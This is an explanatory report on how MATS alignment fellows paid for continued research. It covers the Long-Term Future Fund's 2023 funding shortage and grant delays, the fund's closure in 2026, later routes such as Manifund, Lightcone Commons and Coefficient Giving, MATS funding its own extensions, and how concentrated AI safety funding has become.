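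The previous cohort had faced the same problem on a smaller scale. Open Philanthropy's money for the London extension came in April 2023, but at least one fellow, Jonathan Ng, also received a personal grant from the LTFF in May to continue a MATS project.

### Sixty people finishing on the same day

Every fellow had to submit the research plan about halfway through the research phase, in early August. Many reused parts of it in an application to the LTFF, and Thomas Larsen, one of the fund's managers, held a workshop for them on how the fund made decisions. This was useful preparation, but it also meant many fellows were ready to apply at about the same time.

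The fund then took about two months on average to decide. A fellow who applied on 5 August would have heard in early October, more than two weeks after the extension began, and received the money around the end of that month. To hear by 18 September, the fellow would have needed to apply around 18 July, in the second week of research.

Savings from the stipend might not have covered the wait. At $40 an hour, the rate MATS later gave for that summer, eight weeks of full-time research came to $12,800. MATS also provided housing. A fellow who saved half of that pay and then spent $5,000 a month would have run out of money around 10 October, about three weeks before the grant arrived. In another report, MATS put the stipend at $4,800 a month, which would have left even less. Fellows who had entered the United States under its visa waiver programme could stay for at most 90 days, so someone who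 arrived on 10 July had to leave by early October, even if the fund had not replied.

The fellows' applications would also have been a problem for the fund, which had received about 90 applications a month in early 2023. If all 33 fellows who wanted to join the extension had applied at once, they would have added more than a third of a normal month's work in a few days. At $30,000 each, their requests would have totaled $990,000, almost exactly what the fund had in the bank in early July. The managers would also have needed references from the same 15 mentors in the same few weeks.

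Because the fellows in a MATS cohort applied for grants at about the same time, a bad month for the fund could affect nearly everyone who needed one. Sixty career changers applying on their own would probably have spread their applications over the year, so the fund could have paid for some of them out of each month's donations and asked others to wait without ending a project already under way.

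### Applications blocked for lack of money

In the fundraising appeal that Linch published, Oliver Habryka wrote that a lack of money was blocking a number of grants that he could judge fairly directly and that looked like solid opportunities. The backlog arose partly because so many MATS fellows were applying to continue their research. He considered their applications highly urgent and better than usual.

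Habryka's praise for the applications is more convincing because he had reservations about the fund. He had avoided raising money for it in public and was unsure how much good it could do with more than about $2 million. He did not say how many of the applications came from MATS fellows, or how many the fund would have approved with more money. Asya Bergal, the fund's chair, had not looked closely at its highest-rated applications and neither endorsed nor disputed his judgement.

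Open Philanthropy was the main alternative. In the question session that Zhang hosted in September, Bergal said she thought it might fund some of the MATS fellows, but it had very little time to consider them. Ajeya Cotra, its only grantmaker for technical research, wrote in a comment on Hobbhahn's *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) that she had started making grants in November 2022 and spent her first few months entirely on applicants affected by FTX, most of them academics. Since then she had been busy with renewals and referrals, and she had held off on inviting open applications because she could not have kept up with them. Replacing FTX's grants thus left Open Philanthropy with less time for new applicants in 2023.

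Some fellows did get money from the LTFF. The public list of grants by Zhang and colleagues includes at least seven between August 2023 and February 2024 for people continuing MATS research:

| Date | Recipient | Sum | Length | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Anonymous | $48,451 | 6 months | $8,075 |
| September 2023 | Shashwat Goel | $12,000 | 3 months | $4,000 |
| October 2023 | Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski | $27,892 | 3 months | $9,297 |
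| October 2023 | Hoagy Cunningham | $35,923 | Not stated | |
| January 2024 | Chris Mathwin | $28,325 | 6 months | $4,721 |
| January 2024 | Anonymous | $7,400 | 4 months, part-time | $1,850 |
| February 2024 | Keith Wynroe | $22,395 | 5 months | $4,479 |

These add up to $182,386. The true total is probably higher, because some grantees asked the fund not to list their grants and some descriptions may leave out a connection to MATS. A few of the recipients may have come from earlier cohorts. Mathwin's grant paid for independent work after the extension ended on 1 January, so fellows who had funding for the autumn could face the same problem again three and a half months later.

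### Did fewer than half get funding?

On 21 September 2023 Thomas Kwa, one of the two researchers whom the LTFF would pay that October for work they had already done, commented on Hobbhahn's post that fewer than half of "this round of MATS scholars" had received funding for independent research. He thought this was one of several signs that money was very tight. Others were that the Center for AI Safety was not hiring because it lacked funds, and that FAR AI, another research organisation, would hire only one research engineer in the next few months. Fellows who could not get grants would therefore find fewer jobs too.

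Kwa did not give a count, cite a source or name the cohort. He almost certainly meant the summer 2023 fellows, since they had finished their research phase three weeks earlier and begun the extension three days earlier.

Kwa's claim that fewer than half of the fellows had funding fits the programme's own figures, but these make it look less alarming. The 25 people in the extension were 42% of the 60 fellows, but 76% of the 33 who had applied. If everyone in the extension had a grant and nobody else did, Kwa was right, but most of the fellows who wanted to stay on had funding.

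The real numbers could be better or worse than that. MATS may have accepted some people who had no outside money, and other fellows may have applied for grants without wanting to join the extension. Kwa also wrote before the funders had finished making grants, since at least two of the LTFF's grants to MATS fellows date from October. No public count shows how many fellows applied for grants or how many the funders turned down.

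Kwa later added a note to his comment saying he had become less sure that these organisations' work was valuable enough to prove that the field needed more money. He did not change what he had written about MATS.

### Were some of the refusals right?

Vaidehi Agarwalla replied to Kwa the next day that it was unclear how good someone should have to be to get funding for independent research. She thought such research suited few people and was incredibly hard for someone fairly junior to do well, so it was not necessarily bad that some MATS fellows were not funded. Kwa called this a fair point.

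Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently started the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, shared some of her doubts. He considered independent research a temporary solution for a small group, since almost nobody with a family or an established career would take the risk. But he thought the answer was to create more organisations that could employ people. *There should be more AI safety orgs* set a rough goal for at least half of MATS fellows to find jobs immediately after the programme, and Hobbhahn thought the field was not close to meeting it.

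MATS itself expected that some fellows in the cohort would never do alignment research valuable enough to justify mentoring them. It thought it could have identified these fellows from their applications.

The mentors were more positive. MATS asked them how strongly they supported each fellow's research continuing, on a scale where 5 meant undecided and 10 meant they would be very disappointed if it stopped. Mentors gave 94% of fellows a 7 or higher. One commenter pointed out that people tend to score generously on such scales, so a 7 or 8 may mean little. Mentors gave 46% of fellows a 9 or 10, which is close to the share who entered the extension. But one mentor commented that they had given 7s and 8s to people they were excited about, so a cutoff at 9 would leave out some good researchers.

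The LTFF's managers also saw drawbacks in independent research. When Gabriel Mukobi asked for help with a master's degree, they compared him with the MATS graduates who were just good enough to fund. They thought he was more self-motivated and self-directed than the typical graduate. They also expected a master's degree to carry fewer personal risks than independent research, because universities offer more social and mental health support. But he might get less alignment mentoring than a fellow in the MATS extension.

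Agarwalla was probably right about some fellows, but a shortage of money is a poor way to decide which ones should stop. The fund was holding back applications that it would have approved a few months earlier, and Habryka thought those from MATS were unusually good. A fellow who had to stop in September also lost the chance to finish work that might have led to a job. Fellows usually turned their research into a first publication during the extension, and by the end of the summer they saw a weak publication record as their main obstacle to a career in alignment.

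### Where the 2022 and 2023 fellows went

The best figures come from a survey that MATS ran in early and mid 2024. It received answers from 72 people, or 46% of participants in the first four programmes, from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023.

| Current work | Share of respondents | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Working or interning on AI alignment or control | 49% | 35 |
| Doing alignment research independently | 29% | 21 |
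| Working or interning on making AI more capable | 1.4% | 1 |
| Something else | 21% | 15 |

Just over half of the respondents had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round of interviews. Among those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. Two-thirds had published alignment research during or after the programme, most often as a post on LessWrong.

These results are encouraging, but more than half of the alumni did not answer the survey. The 56 respondents who were working on alignment made up about 36% of all alumni, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if every non-respondent had left the field, to 90%, if they had all stayed. People who had left presumably had less reason to reply, so the 78% among respondents is probably too high for alumni as a whole.

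The survey also combined four cohorts and did not separate grant recipients from other fellows, so it cannot show what happened to people the LTFF turned down or kept waiting in 2023. Its category for independent research did not distinguish between people with a year's funding and people living on savings.

In the written answers, one respondent said they had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and now found short-term grants too stressful. Another called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome" but valued the contacts they had made at MATS. A third was a postdoctoral researcher on other topics who thought about alignment in their spare time. Several others had started organisations, including Timaeus and Cadenza Labs, which might later employ researchers like these three.

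*Where do MATS alumni go?*, a larger survey from 2025, is of little help here. It notes that its 123 respondents came mostly from later cohorts, and that successful alumni who had stayed in touch were more likely to answer.

### Paying researchers three months at a time

The LTFF might have supported more fellows by paying them in instalments, as the sceptical donor had proposed. The donor based the figure of 14 researchers instead of ten on Parikh's estimate that $100 now was worth $140 in three months.

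Suppose the fund has $300,000 in September, hopes for another $120,000 in December, and has 14 good applicants who each want $30,000 for six months.

| | Full grants | Half now, half in December |
|---|---|---|
| Start in September | 10 | 14 |
| Money left in September | $0 | $90,000 |
| If the $120,000 arrives | The other 4 start in December | All 14 continue |
| If nothing arrives | 10 finish and 4 never start | 6 continue and 8 stop after three months |

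Both methods pay for the same amount of research: 84 months of work if the money arrives and 60 if it does not. Instalments allow four people to start three months earlier, but leave all 14 unsure whether they will have an income after December. Four MATS fellows who had to wait until December might well have taken other jobs. But the fund's managers expected that paying in instalments would also lead people to look for other jobs and leave. Zhang added that someone leading a project would find it hard to hire anyone on such terms.

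These objections were weaker for MATS fellows than for most applicants. The extension lasted 15 weeks, so a three-month grant would have covered most of it, and the LTFF gave Goel and Dombrowski grants of that length. Fellows would still have had to reapply soon after starting, so instalments would have worked much better if the fund could have promised a quick decision on the second half.

Several people doubted Parikh's figure. One reader calculated that it implied a return of 160% a year, and thought that if money were so much more useful now, regular donors would give earlier or someone would take out a loan. The reader also wondered whether any grantee would prefer $10,000 now to $14,000 in three months. Daniel Eth, a guest manager, replied that this was the wrong comparison, because the fund would not give the same person a larger grant later. The fund had unusually good applications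 that summer, and Parikh expected the applications it could only just afford a few months later to be less valuable per dollar.

Another reader offered a kind of loan, in which they would donate to the LTFF immediately if it sent 120% of the sum to EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund in December. Parikh's estimate would have justified twice that 20% cost. Zhang liked the idea but wanted to see first how much the public appeal would raise.

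Parikh described the estimate as mostly a gut impression. He also guessed that $100 now was worth about $350 in six months, after Open Philanthropy's match had ended. Most of that difference came from the match, which turned $100 into $300. Without it, a donor would have had to give $300 to provide the same amount, so urgency accounted for the other $50, a premium of about 17%.

Zhang was not sure he agreed with the 40% either. If the fund had not announced its shortage, he would probably have preferred an extra $10,000 at once to $20,000 in December, an even stronger preference for early money. Once the fund had asked for help, he expected donors to respond and the advantage of early money to shrink. On 22 September he wrote that the fund had enough new donations to pay for its best applications for some months. By then, 40% was probably too high.

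The fund could not plan around a gift that might not come, but Zhang thought it could probably borrow against a firm promise. The donor who had proposed instalments accepted that Parikh's answer had not addressed the choice between certain and uncertain money. If the fund got such a loan, a written promise of money for December would have been nearly as useful to waiting fellows as a donation in September.

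### What repeated grants could buy

Logan Smith's research is an example of what LTFF grants could achieve when the fund kept renewing them. Zhang and colleagues reported that the fund had supported him for two years with $40,000 every six months, or about $160,000 in total. During this time, he and his team published a paper that used sparse autoencoders to study language models. The fund also supported the paper's first author, Hoagy Cunningham, with an October 2023 grant to draft a paper during MATS and do further research.

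Researchers at the time commonly thought that a single neuron in a language model represented several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe the model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a long list. Researchers hoped that each item would match one recognisable concept.

Zhang considered this work and similar research from Anthropic among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. He also believed Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had paid to work on the method.

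A senior figure in technical AI safety read an early version of the fund's report and strongly disagreed. This person thought Anthropic's research was much more valuable than the independent work, which did not settle the question, because Anthropic's gave other researchers enough evidence to build on the method. Both had come out at about the same time, so the field would have had Anthropic's results anyway. Zhang found the argument plausible but not overwhelming, and said he lacked the technical knowledge to judge it.

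If the critic was right, the grants added less to what the field knew than Zhang thought. If Zhang was right that some of the researchers went on to jobs at Anthropic, the grants may still have been worthwhile as training. But the fund chose this example as a highlight, so it is not typical of what a $40,000 grant produced. Smith also had four times as long as someone on a single six-month grant.

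Sparse autoencoders were most fashionable in 2023 and 2024. Researchers still use them but have since questioned how much the method helps in practice and how often neurons mix unrelated concepts.

The early success made it harder for later applicants to get the same kind of grant. Zhang and colleagues reported that the LTFF had become more selective about funding mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. They thought the area now had more money and jobs from other sources, partly because of the fund's own grantees. They called the change mild to moderate, but about a fifth of the summer 2023 cohort's final projects had involved this kind of research.

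## How support after fellowships was funded from 2024 to 2026

The LTFF had recovered from its funding shortage by March 2024, but it closed in August 2026. By then MATS was raising the money for its own extension phase, so most of its fellows no longer needed a personal grant to continue their research.

### The last years of the Long-Term Future Fund

After the shortage, the LTFF tried to become more stable and independent. Linch Zhang joined EA Funds full-time to work mainly on the fund. Zhang and colleagues reported that the LTFF had distanced itself from Open Philanthropy since August 2023, partly so that grantees would be more independent of any one funder. EA Funds was also leaving Effective Ventures, whose staff had checked and paid its grants. By 2026 it was legally part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA).

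The LTFF does not seem to have grown again. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (Lundin, 2026) reports that the fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. It made about 536 of these, worth $21 million, in 2020, the second half of 2021, and the period from January 2022 to March 2024. If it had made all the others between April 2024 and July 2026, it would have averaged about ten grants and $500,000 a month. The true averages must be lower, because some of them date from before 2020 or from the first half of 2021. In the eleven months to March 2024, the fund paid nearly 13 grants a month.

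The managers announced the closure on 11 August 2026. Few others funded AI safety when the LTFF began, but EA Funds (2026) pointed out that several funders now had large programmes for technical research and career transitions. The managers also had other work they thought was more valuable. They believed that people who mostly do research or run organisations make better grant decisions than full-time grantmakers, but they accepted that handling many small grants at CEA takes someone's full attention. The LTFF had never had enough full-time attention, which was one reason for its late replies to applicants in 2023.

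Of the about $3.7 million left, the managers set aside $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects, and $0.9 million for a new fund. They planned to give out most of the $2.8 million through Lightcone Commons, a platform that one of them, Oliver Habryka, had just started. Lightcone waived its fees on this money to avoid a conflict of interest. A commenter replied that the bigger problem was that, in such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

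Applicants who were still waiting fared better than those in 2023. The LTFF promised each of them an answer, and it had already passed on their applications to Lightcone Commons if the applicants had agreed to share them with other funders. Some LTFF managers also continued to make grants part-time through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), a separate AI safety fund.

### The Transformative AI Fund

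EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund on the day the LTFF announced its closure. The new fund pays for early-stage work on AI safety and governance, and individuals can apply at any time without an introduction. Lowe Lundin runs it full-time and was hiring a second full-time grantmaker in August. Caleb Parikh, who had led the LTFF, became an adviser. Typical grants are $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. The fund started with about $1 million, enough for about 26 grants of the LTFF's average size in 2023–24.

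Lundin did not promise response times. He warned that answers would be slow in the first few months and planned to publish figures in a quarterly report before the end of 2026. This avoids the LTFF's mistake of giving dates it could not meet, but it does not help a fellow with two months of savings decide whether to wait. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* notes that the charity has not yet evaluated the new fund. The charity had relied on the LTFF for its recommendations after assessing it in 2023, but did not think that assessment applied to a fund with new managers.

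The new fund may also suit recent fellows less well than the LTFF did. Lundin thinks the field has many ways to train people and far fewer ways to start organisations, so he especially wants to support founders. A fellow who plans to start a small research group fits this aim better than one who needs $30,000 to finish a paper.

### Regrants and quarterly rounds

Manifund's regranting resembles the Future Fund's, but with much smaller budgets. A regrantor can fund a project without asking a committee to rank it against others. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants worth $2.0 million between April 2025 and June 2026. More than half were for under $10,000, which would cover less than two months of support at $5,000 a month. Much of the money went to organisations, including $365,000 to the research group Forethought.

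A few of the grants were similar to the ones newcomers used to get from the LTFF. Joel Becker gave $32,000 for a three-month move into AI safety research and software engineering, and $38,000 listed as general career support. Neel Nanda, who has mentored MATS fellows since at least 2023, gave $19,000 to a project from the tenth MATS programme. Fellows have an advantage over people who have studied alone, because several of Manifund's regrantors have mentored or run MATS and may already know their work.

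Lightspeed Grants, which opened in the summer of 2023, tried to make funding decisions faster. *Launching Lightspeed Grants* attributes some delays to donors who each wait to see whether another will fund a project first. AI Safety Support had lost a possible donor this way. The program's long-term goal was to answer most applicants within two weeks, but the first round had a slower target.

Lightspeed used software that Lightcone Infrastructure had developed with others for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Habryka built *Lightcone Commons* on the same technology in July 2026. Evaluators rank the projects they would fund. Donors can follow one or more evaluators, choose projects themselves, or both. When two donors choose the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets.

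For example, suppose one donor has $2 million and would give a researcher up to $30,000, while another has $6 million and would give up to $45,000. They split the first $30,000 one to three, so the smaller donor pays $7,500 and the larger pays $22,500. The larger donor then pays the remaining $15,000 alone. Neither gains by waiting for the other, because the software adjusts both shares whenever either changes their mind.

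The first round closed on 22 August, and applicants were due to hear back by 22 October. Habryka expected donors to give $15 million to $25 million, including about $2 million each from the LTFF and the ARM Fund. By November, Lightcone Commons had chosen the grants and published a report on them.

Later rounds are due every three months, so someone who has just missed a deadline can face a long wait. The autumn 2026 MATS programme ended on 4 December. A fellow who applied the next day would probably enter a round closing in late February and get a decision in late April. Donors then have two months to pay, so the money might not arrive until late June.

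Habryka planned a quicker option for such cases, in which a donor gives a trusted person a budget for immediate grants. If that person gives a researcher $10,000 and the next round awards the researcher $30,000, the first $10,000 goes back into the budget and the researcher receives the other $20,000. This is a sensible form of bridge funding because the same budget can support someone else in the next round. But the researcher has to find someone with a budget, and if the round rejects the project, the $10,000 may not return to the budget.

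### Coefficient Giving, governments and companies

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, still funds individuals who are building or changing careers to reduce catastrophic risks. It takes applications at any time, aims to decide within six weeks, and may decide sooner if an applicant asks. The fellow who applied on 5 December would therefore hear by about 16 January. For several weeks from May 2026, Coefficient Giving assessed applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation with its own career-transition grants, but kept the final decision. Joint assessment may have sped up decisions, but it made applicants to both organisations less likely to get two separate opinions.

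| Route | Who decides | Time to an answer | Usual size of grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund | One regrantor | Depends on the regrantor | Mostly under $10,000 |
| Lightcone Commons | Donors, often following evaluators | Two to five months | No standard size |
| Coefficient Giving's career funding | Its own staff | About six weeks | No standard size |
| Transformative AI Fund | A small full-time team | No target yet | $10,000 to $150,000 |

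Government money had also become available, but mostly for established researchers. The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI reports receiving more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. Its staff shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and sent full proposals to expert reviewers. Sixty won funding. If they shared the whole £27 million, the average grant would be £450,000, about ten times what a recent fellow might need for six months. A fellow is more likely to benefit by getting a job on one of these projects than by winning a grant.

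AI companies also offer some paid placements. The Anthropic Residency lasts six weeks to six months, but cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) describes it as a programme for established technical leaders. Companies help newcomers more through mentoring. In MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the mentors from Anthropic report that their fellows often receive further funding and mentorship to finish their projects.

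### How MATS came to fund its own extensions

In the winter of 2023–24, MATS was still short of money. It accepted 63 of 429 applicants and again could not give mentors as many fellows as they wanted. Open Philanthropy gave $732,631 to AI Safety Support for the programme, or about $11,600 per fellow.

MATS and AI Safety Support cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour to stretch their budget. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues estimated that the saving paid for about 18 more fellows. In their survey, the lowest stipend that former fellows said they would have accepted averaged $2,160 a month, less than half of the new rate of $4,800. But 35% said they would have taken part without a stipend, often because they had savings or a job to return to. The survey also left out people who had stayed away because the stipend was too low, and the organisers knew of one such person.

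Open Philanthropy's grant would have covered stipends of $4,800 a month for about two and a half months, with nothing left for an extension. During the programme, fellows became less worried about most obstacles to a career in alignment, such as finding mentors and collaborators, but more worried about funding.

By October 2024 Open Philanthropy was paying for some extensions through a programme grant. According to Longterm Wiki, a website that collects grant records, Open Philanthropy gave AI Safety Support $709,567 so that up to ten MATS mentors and fellows could continue their research, or about $71,000 each if all ten places were filled. A single funding decision covered the whole group, whereas in 2023 each fellow had needed a separate one.

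A much larger grant followed in May 2025. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support* records $23,648,000 from Open Philanthropy over two years. The website marks this entry as having failed its source check, but MATS's own accounts support it. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists a payment of $11,823,980 from the same funder in July 2025, $20 less than half the grant. The list shows no cash donations for 2026, so it does not confirm that the second half has arrived.

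Because the grant was for general support, MATS could decide for itself how much to spend on extensions. By 2026 its terms were very different from those of summer 2023:

| | Summer 2023 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research phase | 8 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Source of living costs in the extension | Usually a personal grant from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy | MATS |
| Length of extension | 15 weeks | 6 to 12 months |
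| Extension stipend | Whatever the fellow's grant allowed | $7,680 a month |
| Computing budget in the extension | Whatever the fellow's grant allowed | $8,000 a month |
| Share of fellows extended | 42% | About 75%, based on recent cohorts |

MATS has given several figures for the share of fellows who continue, shown in the last row. In January 2026 it gave a figure of about 75%, and in its announcement for autumn 2026 it gave one of over 80%. But MATS's *Frequently asked questions* says that about 80% of fellows who *apply* to continue are accepted, and the share of all fellows who continue cannot be higher than that. The January figure is therefore the most plausible.

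Fellows still have to apply for the extension, but to MATS instead of an outside funder. MATS bases its decision on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's written plan and final presentation. The extension starts about two weeks after the main phase. The gap was about as short in 2023, but money from the LTFF could arrive weeks after the extension had begun.

MATS estimated in January 2026 that the extension made up about 60% of the total time fellows spent in the programme. The extension gives them much longer to finish a first paper than fellows had in 2023.

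### A longer fellowship as an alternative

Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, runs the Astra Fellowship there. *Astra Fellowship 2027* (Isaac O, 2026) describes the programme as five months long and fully funded. In the winter of 2023–24, Constellation's programmes paid the same stipend as MATS, so pay mattered little in choosing between them.

Astra fellows know from the start that their funding will last five months. The next MATS programme, in winter 2027, guarantees only 12 weeks, at $1,600 a week, but about three-quarters of fellows can expect at least six more months. Astra looks safer for someone who has no savings and is unsure of getting a mentor's endorsement. A fellow who does well at MATS gets at least nearly nine months in total, and possibly more than a year. MATS can also stop funding after 12 weeks if the research is not working, while a five-month fellowship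 has to commit its money before there are any results.

### What the new design solves

A programme that funds its own extensions removes most of the problems fellows had in 2023. Fellows no longer need to write a grant application in the middle of their research or wait for an outside funder to reply, and the people who decide on extensions have already seen weeks of their work. Outside funders also no longer receive dozens of urgent applications from the same cohort at once.

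The LTFF would have struggled to do this. MATS's summer 2026 cohort had 120 fellows, according to Longterm Wiki. If 90 of them continued for six months at $7,680 a month, their stipends would cost about $4.1 million. That is more than the LTFF had left when it closed, and more than it spent in eight months in 2023–24. With the full computing budget, the total would be about $8.5 million for one cohort, and MATS runs three a year.

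The new design does less for the other quarter of fellows, about 30 people in a cohort of 120. Some have a job or a degree to return to. The rest must use the routes described above, and a funder may wonder why MATS did not give them an extension. An outside grant no longer helps make up for a lukewarm opinion from MATS, so the mentor's willingness to endorse the fellow matters much more.

Fellows who get an extension may face the same gap six or twelve months later. They should have better publications and contacts by then, but they will still need a job or another grant. In August 2026 MATS announced a Residency that pays for 6 to 24 months of further research. The Residency takes at most 30 people a year and gives them four to eight weeks of support at the end to help them move on. One track is open to former fellows who are temporarily unable to join a leading AI company, but not to people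 new to research. Applications for the first intake closed on 31 October and final offers are due in late December, so applicants need savings or another income while they wait.

People who never get into a fellowship benefit least from this funding. MATS turned down 366 applicants in the winter of 2023–24 alone. When more of the money for newcomers goes through fellowships, a rejection matters more because it also rules out a funded extension. Personal grants remain the main alternative for people who study alone, have family obligations that keep them from spending months in Berkeley or London, or want to work on something no mentor has chosen.

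### One grant for a whole cohort

The new design also makes many fellows depend on the same grant. MATS received about $20.9 million in cash in 2025, up from about $6.2 million in 2024. About 96% of the 2025 money came from Open Philanthropy and its partner foundation, Good Ventures. MATS's other donors gave about $880,000 that year, which would have covered six months of stipends for only 19 fellows.

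If 90 fellows each applied for their own grant with an 80% chance of success, an average of 18 would get nothing, but it would be almost impossible for all 90 to fail if the decisions were independent. If MATS instead applied for one grant to cover everyone, with a 95% chance of success, an average of only 4.5 fellows would go unfunded, but there would be a one in twenty chance that all 90 did.

The old system was less safe than this example suggests. Most fellows applied to the same two funders at about the same time, so the decisions were not independent. Moving to a different fellowship would not always have reduced the risk, because Open Philanthropy also funded other organisations. In 2025 it gave $2,344,072 for AI fellowships at ERA, another training programme, and $1,647,005 to the London Initiative for Safe AI, a research centre.

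A programme can respond to a loss of funding in ways that individual fellows cannot. If MATS learns in January that a grant will end in the summer, it can accept fewer new fellows and use the money to keep paying the current ones. This protects people who have already left a job or moved country, rather than applicants who have not yet done so. It works only if the warning comes early enough or if MATS has money in reserve. In 2023–24 MATS deliberately kept little in reserve. Rocket and colleagues wrote that they were unlikely to save much for a later programme when the money could pay for another fellow in the next one.

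The grant's two years, counted from May 2025, end in May 2027. A current fellow who starts a 12-month extension in December 2026 will finish in December 2027, and a fellow from the winter 2027 programme could continue until the spring of 2028. MATS may already have set aside money for them or expect the grant to be renewed. To protect them fully, it would need to hold each fellow's whole stipend before the extension begins. For 90 people on 12-month extensions, that would be about $8.3 million.

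## What the two shocks show about dependence on a few funders

By 2025 MATS got nearly all of its cash from one funder and its partner foundation. People in the field had worried about this kind of dependence since the FTX collapse, and many had concluded that AI safety needed more funders. They reasoned that most of the money for newcomers came from a few donors, so when one failed, many researchers lost their income at about the same time and had few other places to apply. If the money had come from more donors who did not depend on each other, fewer people would have been in trouble at once.

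### Three funds with overlapping donors

The number of funds is a poor measure of how much researchers depend on a few funders, because several funds can rely on the same donor. In 2022 a newcomer could apply to Open Philanthropy or the LTFF, or get money from the Future Fund through a regrantor. But the LTFF itself depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, and the Future Fund had listed a grant for it.

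Open Philanthropy and EA Funds also shared people. According to the 2023 appeal that Linch published, the chair of the LTFF and the former chair of its sister fund for community building both worked at Open Philanthropy, which had supplied 84% of the sister fund's money in 2022. Open Philanthropy also supplied $5 million of the $20 million that the US National Science Foundation planned to spend on AI safety research in 2023 and 2024, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*.

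Suppose a researcher applies to three funds. Each fund has a 10% chance of having no money in any year, and a fund that has money approves the researcher half the time.

| Who supplies the money | Chance that all three funds have none | Chance that the researcher gets no grant |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate donors | 0.1% | 16.6% |
| Two donors, one of whom supplies two funds | 1% | 17.9% |
| One donor for all three funds | 10% | 21.3% |

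For one researcher in an average year, relying on one shared donor instead of three adds less than five percentage points to the risk of getting no funding, because most rejections have nothing to do with donors failing.

The difference is much larger for a group. With one donor, 100 such researchers would all go without a grant about one year in ten. With three separate donors, all the funds would run out of money about one year in a thousand. Someone rejected by three funds in an ordinary year can look for a job or an emergency grant without much extra competition, but in a year when all the funds run out, they compete with 99 others.

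### Measuring the concentration

A common way to measure dependence on a few sources is to take each source's share of the money, square it, add up the squares, and divide one by the total:

effective number of sources = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Economists call the sum of the squares of each source's share of the money the Herfindahl index. One divided by the index is the effective number of sources. Four equal sources give an effective number of four. If one source provides 70% of the money and three others provide 10% each, the index is 0.52 and the effective number is about 1.9, so the money is about as concentrated as if it came from two equal sources.

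In 2022 the LTFF got about 40% of its income from Open Philanthropy, 50% from direct donations and the rest from other institutions. If the direct donors all acted as one, the fund's effective number of funders was 2.4. If they were very numerous and acted independently, it was nearly 6. The lower figure is probably more accurate, because many of these donors seem to have cut back at the same time.

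Open Philanthropy's matching offer of August 2023 temporarily increased its share of the fund's money. If other donors gave just enough to claim the full match, Open Philanthropy supplied two-thirds of the new money. But the fund could now get the matching money only by attracting other donors, which gave it a strong reason to look for them.

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* has a table of funding for the whole field in 2024, which adds up to $111.2 million. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, last updated on 1 November 2026, has figures for 2025 and estimates for 2026. Many of its numbers are best guesses, and it counts some money twice when one funder gives through another.

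| Year | Total | Largest funder's share | Effective number of funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $111M | 57% | 2.8 |
| 2025 | $566M | 72% | 1.8 |
| 2026 (expected) | $1,852M | 54% | 3.0 |

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was the largest funder in all three years. The 2024 and 2025 totals are not directly comparable because the 2024 table includes some government and company programmes that the bulletin leaves out. Among the four funders that appear in both, the effective number of funders still fell from 1.6 to 1.2.

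The 2025 result changes little when the inputs are adjusted. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave only 86% of its money to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), but correcting for this leaves the effective number of funders at 1.8. Coefficient Giving says it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2025. Using that figure instead of the bulletin's $409 million raises the effective number to 2.0.

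The effective number for 2026 is probably too high. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, became a second donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026 and supplied $29 million of the $63 million in its main round. Counting that money with Coefficient Giving's lowers the effective number to 2.9. The bulletin also includes an expected $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, but by November the foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants. Without the $250 million, the effective number is about 2.3.

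### How one failure spread

FTX's failure affected other funders most directly through shared donors. The LTFF probably never received most of its Future Fund grant, and other charities that had lost FTX money began asking the same donors for help.

FTX's failure also sent its applicants to the remaining funders. For example, three funds might each receive 100 applications and have enough money for 50. If one closes and its applicants move to the other two, 300 people compete for 100 grants. The success rate falls from 50% to 33%, even though neither remaining fund has lost money. The LTFF was worse off than these funds because its income also fell.

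The fall in technology shares and cryptocurrency would have hurt donors even if FTX had been honest. It reduced Open Philanthropy's assets and probably individual gifts to the LTFF. This weakens the case for simply having more donors, because ten more who had made their money in technology would probably have cut back in the same year. Governments or donors from other industries would have been more useful.

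The recovery took years. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* calculated that longtermist grants were still 13% lower in 2024 than in 2022, although the post's author thought AI was receiving more than before.

### The case for independent funders

EA Funds wanted to become more independent partly so that small projects could disagree with Open Philanthropy without worrying about their future funding. This matters especially for a newcomer, who may need to apply to the same funder again in six months and has no employer to fall back on. EA Funds also wanted to support reasonable views that few grantmakers held. But Zhang expected the LTFF's outlook to change little after Bergal left, making it only a bit less likely to repeat Open Philanthropy's mistakes.

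A grantee's public statements can affect their funding. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant to John Wentworth, the independent researcher who had mentored MATS fellows, because of statements it found objectionable and contrary to its values. He had already received a faster grant from the fund. A funder may have good reasons for such a decision, but the decision does much less harm to a researcher who can apply to other funders.

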